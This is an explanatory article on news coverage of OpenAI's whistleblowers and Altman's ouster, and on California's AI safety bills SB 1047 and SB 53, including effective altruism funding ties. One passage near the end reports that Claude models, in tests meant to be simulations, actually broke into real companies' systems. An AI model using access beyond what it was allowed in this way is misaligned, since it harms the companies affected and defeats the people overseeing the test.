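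Kokotajlo later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of about 50 pages that he described to Lawfare as a best guess at the most likely course of events. In his job before OpenAI, he had predicted that artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2050. It is too early to know whether his 2027 forecast is right, but it looks much less eccentric than it did in June 2024 because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

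His most specific accusation was that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested in India a version of its Bing search engine that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did so without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told Roose that the tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was one sign that the group's public charges did little to satisfy some of the people who covered AI.

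Kokotajlo was right about the test, and the Times amended the article. In the version reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024), Shaw "initially denied" the claims, and a new paragraph says Microsoft confirmed them after publication. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places this confirmation after the New Yorker investigation of 2026, but the blog's copy, which already includes it, dates from June 2024. The NZ Herald reprint still has the old wording, which gives only Microsoft's denial, so its readers, and probably those of other early reprints, don't learn that the claims were true.

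In a paragraph on OpenAI's legal battles, Roose also disclosed in a one-sentence parenthesis that the Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. The disclosure is clear, and it gives readers a reason to check whether the paper was too hard on OpenAI. The paper was not too hard on OpenAI about India, the only point in the article that Microsoft denied.

Roose was hard on OpenAI's former directors in one respect. He wrote that the company was still recovering from "an attempted coup", the term Altman's side preferred, in which directors had voted to fire Altman over concerns about his candor. But the directors were entitled to fire the chief executive, and WilmerHale had found that they acted within their powers. Roose gave the reason for the firing correctly, and by then the Times was explaining it in a single clause that didn't mention effective altruism.

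### A coup by effective altruists?

Farrow and Marantz describe how Altman's supporters came to blame effective altruism for his firing. Afterward, his advisers gathered at his house or joined by phone to make a public case for his return. One of them, the crisis communications specialist Chris Lehane, has insisted that rogue "effective altruists" carried out a coup. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board, told Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". Hoffman's guess was understandable, since he had looked for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found neither, and the board wasn't explaining its decision. It was also convenient for Altman, because people arguing about the directors' beliefs weren't asking what he had told the directors.

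The documents in the New Yorker investigation mostly support the other explanation. In the fall of 2023, Sutskever and some colleagues compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents for the other directors. One memo began with a list of Altman's habits, starting with "Lying". The reprinted version of the Times's December account doesn't mention these memos, but it reports that employees had complained to the board.

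Several of the incidents concerned safety checks. In December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved a range of features in GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about the breach in India, which Altman hadn't mentioned in hours of briefing. In 2023, according to Sutskever's memos, Altman told Murati that the company's top lawyer thought a later model didn't need safety approval. When she asked the lawyer, he said he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI has called the last episode no big deal. Farrow and Marantz concede that neither Sutskever's memos nor similar notes by Anthropic's Dario Amodei contain conclusive evidence.

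These incidents connect the two explanations, which the Times had given side by side. Directors who feared AI needed to know whether new models had passed their safety reviews, and they came to believe that Altman was misinforming them about this. Any conscientious director might have objected, but one who thought the technology could kill everyone had a stronger reason to act. The incidents also make WilmerHale's finding on product safety hard to accept without qualification. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but some of their distrust came from what Altman had told them about safety.

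The Times was right that Murati had been important in Altman's ouster. Farrow and Marantz report that she gave Sutskever material for his memos. Toner later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to the summary *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati, who left OpenAI in September 2024, told the New Yorker reporters that everything she had shared was accurate and that "the board sought feedback". By that account, she answered the directors' questions, but Isaac had written that she approached them.

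Murati was an unreliable ally for the board. The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026) notes that she was the first to sign the employees' letter protesting Altman's firing. Toner testified that Murati didn't seem to understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a pivotal role to play.

Effective altruism's part in OpenAI's history began well before the ouster. Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in its nonprofit days. Holden Karnofsky sat on the board and objected to the terms on which OpenAI created its for-profit arm, because he thought they undervalued the nonprofit. Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy. The December account, as reprinted, includes none of this, though readers would have learned more from it than from the remark about a community that believes AI could destroy humanity. This history helps explain why OpenAI had directors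 who took its mission seriously enough to risk the company, but not why four of them stopped believing Altman.

Altman's return doesn't reveal much about the limits of the movement either, though the Journal had suggested it did. The investment firm Thrive had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. Within hours of the firing, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back. More than 700 of the 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The Times's reporters didn't mention the Thrive deal in their December account, but they had concluded that the winners were Silicon Valley's elite and "deep-pocketed corporate interests".

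## What did the Times report about effective altruism, its money and SB 1047?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the costliest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. The bill split the AI industry and passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Times reported in its main article on the fight that a group with ties to effective altruism had helped shape the bill. That was accurate, but the reporters didn't explain the ties or mention comparable ties and interests among the bill's opponents.

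### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only developers who spent more than $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than $10 million giving such a model a large amount of further training. A start-up that spent less than that adapting a big model would have had no duties as a developer. But the company that built the original would still have had to consider what others might turn it into, which alarmed people who share their models freely.

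Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It would also have had to write a safety plan that covered how it would test for dangers, and publish a version with trade secrets removed. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance each year. Employees who reported violations to the state would have had legal protection, which the OpenAI insiders had also wanted.

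The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

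Wiener had softened the bill on August 15. CJR reported that the attorney general could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before anything dangerous had happened, and that companies no longer had to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. A planned state agency became a board within an existing one. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin presented the changes as a response to productive conversations with industry and academics. He was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the changes "window dressing". ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that Anthropic had opposed the earlier version but supported the bill after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions.

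The bill had wide support among legislators. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The legislature's record gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on August 28 and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Press counts differ; Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), for example, gave 41 to 7 and 29 to 9, probably because some members' votes came in late.

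Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Few of the bill's opponents had asked for a law that covered more models. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by an industry that didn't want to be liable for the harm its models cause.

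### "Ties to effective altruism"

SB 1047 was one of many AI bills in California that year. In *States Take Up A.I. Regulation Amid Federal Standstill*, Kang (2024) reported in June that lawmakers had advanced about 30 measures in a month, including rules against discrimination in housing and health care. She and Cade Metz published an article on SB 1047 on August 14, and the NZ Herald reprinted it.

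The Times traced SB 1047 to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where Wiener had listened to young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discuss the future of AI. He then drew up the bill with input from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The Times called the center "a think tank with ties to effective altruism" and explained that people in the movement had worried for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival. People who supported the bill have told a similar story, in which an acquaintance of theirs explained AI risk to a state senator and learned months later that he had taken it seriously.

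Metz and Kang set out the arguments on both sides. Wiener said that the heads of Google, Meta and OpenAI had already volunteered to test their systems, and that he was asking them to do just that with his bill. Dan Hendrycks, a founder of the Center for AI Safety, said that complex systems always behave in unexpected ways, so somebody should check them for hazards. OpenAI replied that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and that the federal government should handle them.

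The critics' best argument was about open source, the practice of publishing a system's underlying code so that others can build on it. If a company like Meta could face legal action over what strangers did with its model, it might stop publishing, and the start-ups that depended on it would suffer even though the $100 million threshold exempted them from the bill. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, warned that the most powerful systems would then belong to a few corporations.

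The article ended with Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project. He compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person, and said the law should stop people from misusing it. The comparison works for most uses of AI but not for the ones the bill covers, because nobody can cause mass casualties with a kitchen knife. Governments control explosives and dangerous germs before anyone misuses them.

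Parts of the article were out of date within a day, because the amendments removed the separate state agency it described. The bill's critics had also complained that companies would have to promise their models were safe, but the final text required "reasonable care" instead. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, probably a Times article judging by its house style, did report that Wiener had made several concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

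The Times's description of the Center for AI Safety reappeared about a week later, when the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) retold the story of the salons and credited it to the Times. CJR, a magazine that examines journalists' work, also called the center a think tank with ties to effective altruism, but it didn't ask what the ties were. It described effective altruism only as a movement "concerned about AI threats". CJR attributed the input to the center itself, whereas the Times had attributed it to the center's lobbying arm. CJR also wrongly placed the August committee vote in the Senate instead of the Assembly.

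Other outlets used similar words. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), an account of the veto apparently from Politico, mentioned the "ties to the effective altruism movement" of a different group, the Center for AI Policy. By then the phrase was a stock label for groups that worried about AI catastrophes. Readers could not tell from it whether a group had taken millions of dollars from the movement's donors or merely employed people who agreed with them.

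### Following the money

The Center for AI Safety received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and a reporter could have found the grants in Open Philanthropy's public records. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) and Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2023) record the first and last of four grants. The middle two also appear in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) for February and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) for April. Bankman-Fried's exchange had also given the center money. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) cited a court motion in which the bankrupt company said it had transferred at least $6.5 million.

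| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX | At least $6.5 million | Donations that FTX was investigating |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operations |

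Open Philanthropy's four grants totaled about $12.5 million in less than a year. All of them came before Wiener introduced the bill, and they went to the center, not specifically to its lobbying arm, so they are not evidence that anyone paid for SB 1047. But the last one was meant to keep the center running for about a year, which included most of the fight over the bill. The term "exit grant" suggests that Open Philanthropy was ending its support, so the "ties" may have been mostly in the past.

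In 2023 Kevin Roose had described in the Times how much of Anthropic's start-up funding came from people close to effective altruism. But the detailed reporting on the movement's money in AI policy came from Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group, who worked through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

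The think tanks received far more. Politico counted $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and over $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation. It also reported the $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, ten months before the Times mentioned the center's ties.

Politico included responses from the funder and the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. But a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said that the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also endorsed ideological diversity, so it doesn't prove that applicants were tested for their beliefs, but it shows that the funder had hoped to find people who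 shared its concerns.

The critics Politico quoted made the more serious charge that rules against catastrophic risks would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought only a few firms could cope with government licensing. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that such rules would burden the biggest firms, not smaller ones.

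SB 1047 was only a partial test of Levine's view, because it didn't require licenses, but the result favored him. The bill applied only to the most expensive models, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to it, which is hard to explain if they expected it to protect them. Anthropic, which had the closest links to Open Philanthropy, fits his view less well, because it ended up favoring the bill. But it had first asked for a weaker bill, which a company hoping to burden its rivals would have had little reason to do.

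### Was it fair to name the ties?

The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and much of the center's money had come from effective altruism, a movement with a distinctive view of the future. Readers deserve to know who helps write a law, and anyone who thinks that view is mistaken has a reason to examine the bill more carefully. Metz and Kang would have been wrong to leave out this connection, and merely mentioning "ties" was better than nothing.

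The Times should have applied the same standard to everyone. It introduced Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, as a Stanford professor and former Google executive. She had also founded an AI start-up, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. News reports had linked the firm to her company that spring. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, mentioned the start-up, which had by then raised $230 million, and reported that Newsom had chosen Li to help lead his new work on AI policy. Li and Hendrycks may well have both acted out of conviction, but readers learned only about Hendrycks's connections.

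The reporters did identify some of the other interests. They said that Yann LeCun, another opponent, was Meta's chief AI scientist, and that the investor Lauren Wagner had worked for Google and Meta. It is harder to defend their leaving out Anthropic's close ties to effective altruism, which Roose had described in the Times a year earlier. They called the company a "high-profile AI start-up" and reported that it opposed the bill in its current form. Because the article mentioned only the center's ties, readers were not told that organisations close to the movement were on both sides, and the bill looked more like the movement's project than it was.

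The center had partners that the reprinted article doesn't name. Wiener's statement on the veto, published by the California State Senate, included comments from the bill's co-sponsors. The center's lobbying arm was one. The others were Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. The cluster, named CalCompute, became part of the bill and had little to do with extinction. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA later supported the bill too, largely because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work.

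Some of the bill's opponents went much further than the Times. They told readers that the center had written the bill and was linked to Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. FTX did transfer money to the center. But FTX had collapsed 15 months before Wiener introduced the bill, and a jury had already convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so he had no plausible part in it. Mentioning him could only make the bill seem disreputable. Less than two years after FTX fell, a vague phrase about ties to effective altruism could easily have the same effect on readers who knew the movement mainly through him.

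Hendrycks gave up his stake in an AI company after critics attacked him for holding it while he lobbied for the bill. Supporters valued the stake at about $20 million. The critics had a reasonable point, since a safety law could have brought such a company business. Few of the investors who opposed the bill faced similar pressure to give anything up.

Metz and Kang could have solved most of the problem by adding one sentence saying that the center had received about $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruist causes. Readers would then have known how strong the tie was and could have compared it with the money on the other side.

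### More dangerous than a search engine?

Metz and Kang described how AI spreads disinformation and was beginning to take some jobs, then wrote that studies by OpenAI and others had shown that the AI of the time was "not significantly more dangerous than search engines". They also quoted people who feared future AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told Congress that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large biological attacks.

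The statement was stronger than the evidence. In OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, 100 people worked on questions about creating biological threats, half with the internet alone and half with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. This result doesn't show that the two tools are equally safe, and the study looked at only one kind of danger.

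In biology, the comparison held up longer than many people expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, but those models were several months old when the results appeared. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated a newer model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons.

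In computer security the statement is now out of date. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A search engine can't do that. None of the break-ins came close to the bill's definition of critical harm, but the models did damage by their own actions, a danger the bill covered separately from dangerous information.

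The comparison was also a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it seemed, because the bill already excluded harm from information people could reasonably find elsewhere. If a model was no more useful to a terrorist than a search engine, its developer had little to fear from that part of the law. Wiener was trying to prepare for models that would be more useful to a terrorist than a search engine.

### SB 53 and the funding of journalists

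After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a policy for the most advanced models, and Wiener drew on its work for a new bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the new bill to SB 1047 and records that the Senate had passed the new bill 37 to 0. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

SB 53 relies mainly on openness. Large developers with revenue above $500 million must produce detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, according to MultiState (2025). The law aims to prevent catastrophes that hurt more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It omits SB 1047's heavier requirements for a full shutdown and an annual outside audit, but it addresses the kind of risk that many of that bill's critics had dismissed as science fiction.

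Later, people also argued about the movement's money in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders have included Open Philanthropy, pays for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms. People in the AI industry have objected that the center's donors have an interest in what those reporters write. The center says donors have no say in the coverage, but newsrooms that report other groups' ties to effective altruism should disclose their own.
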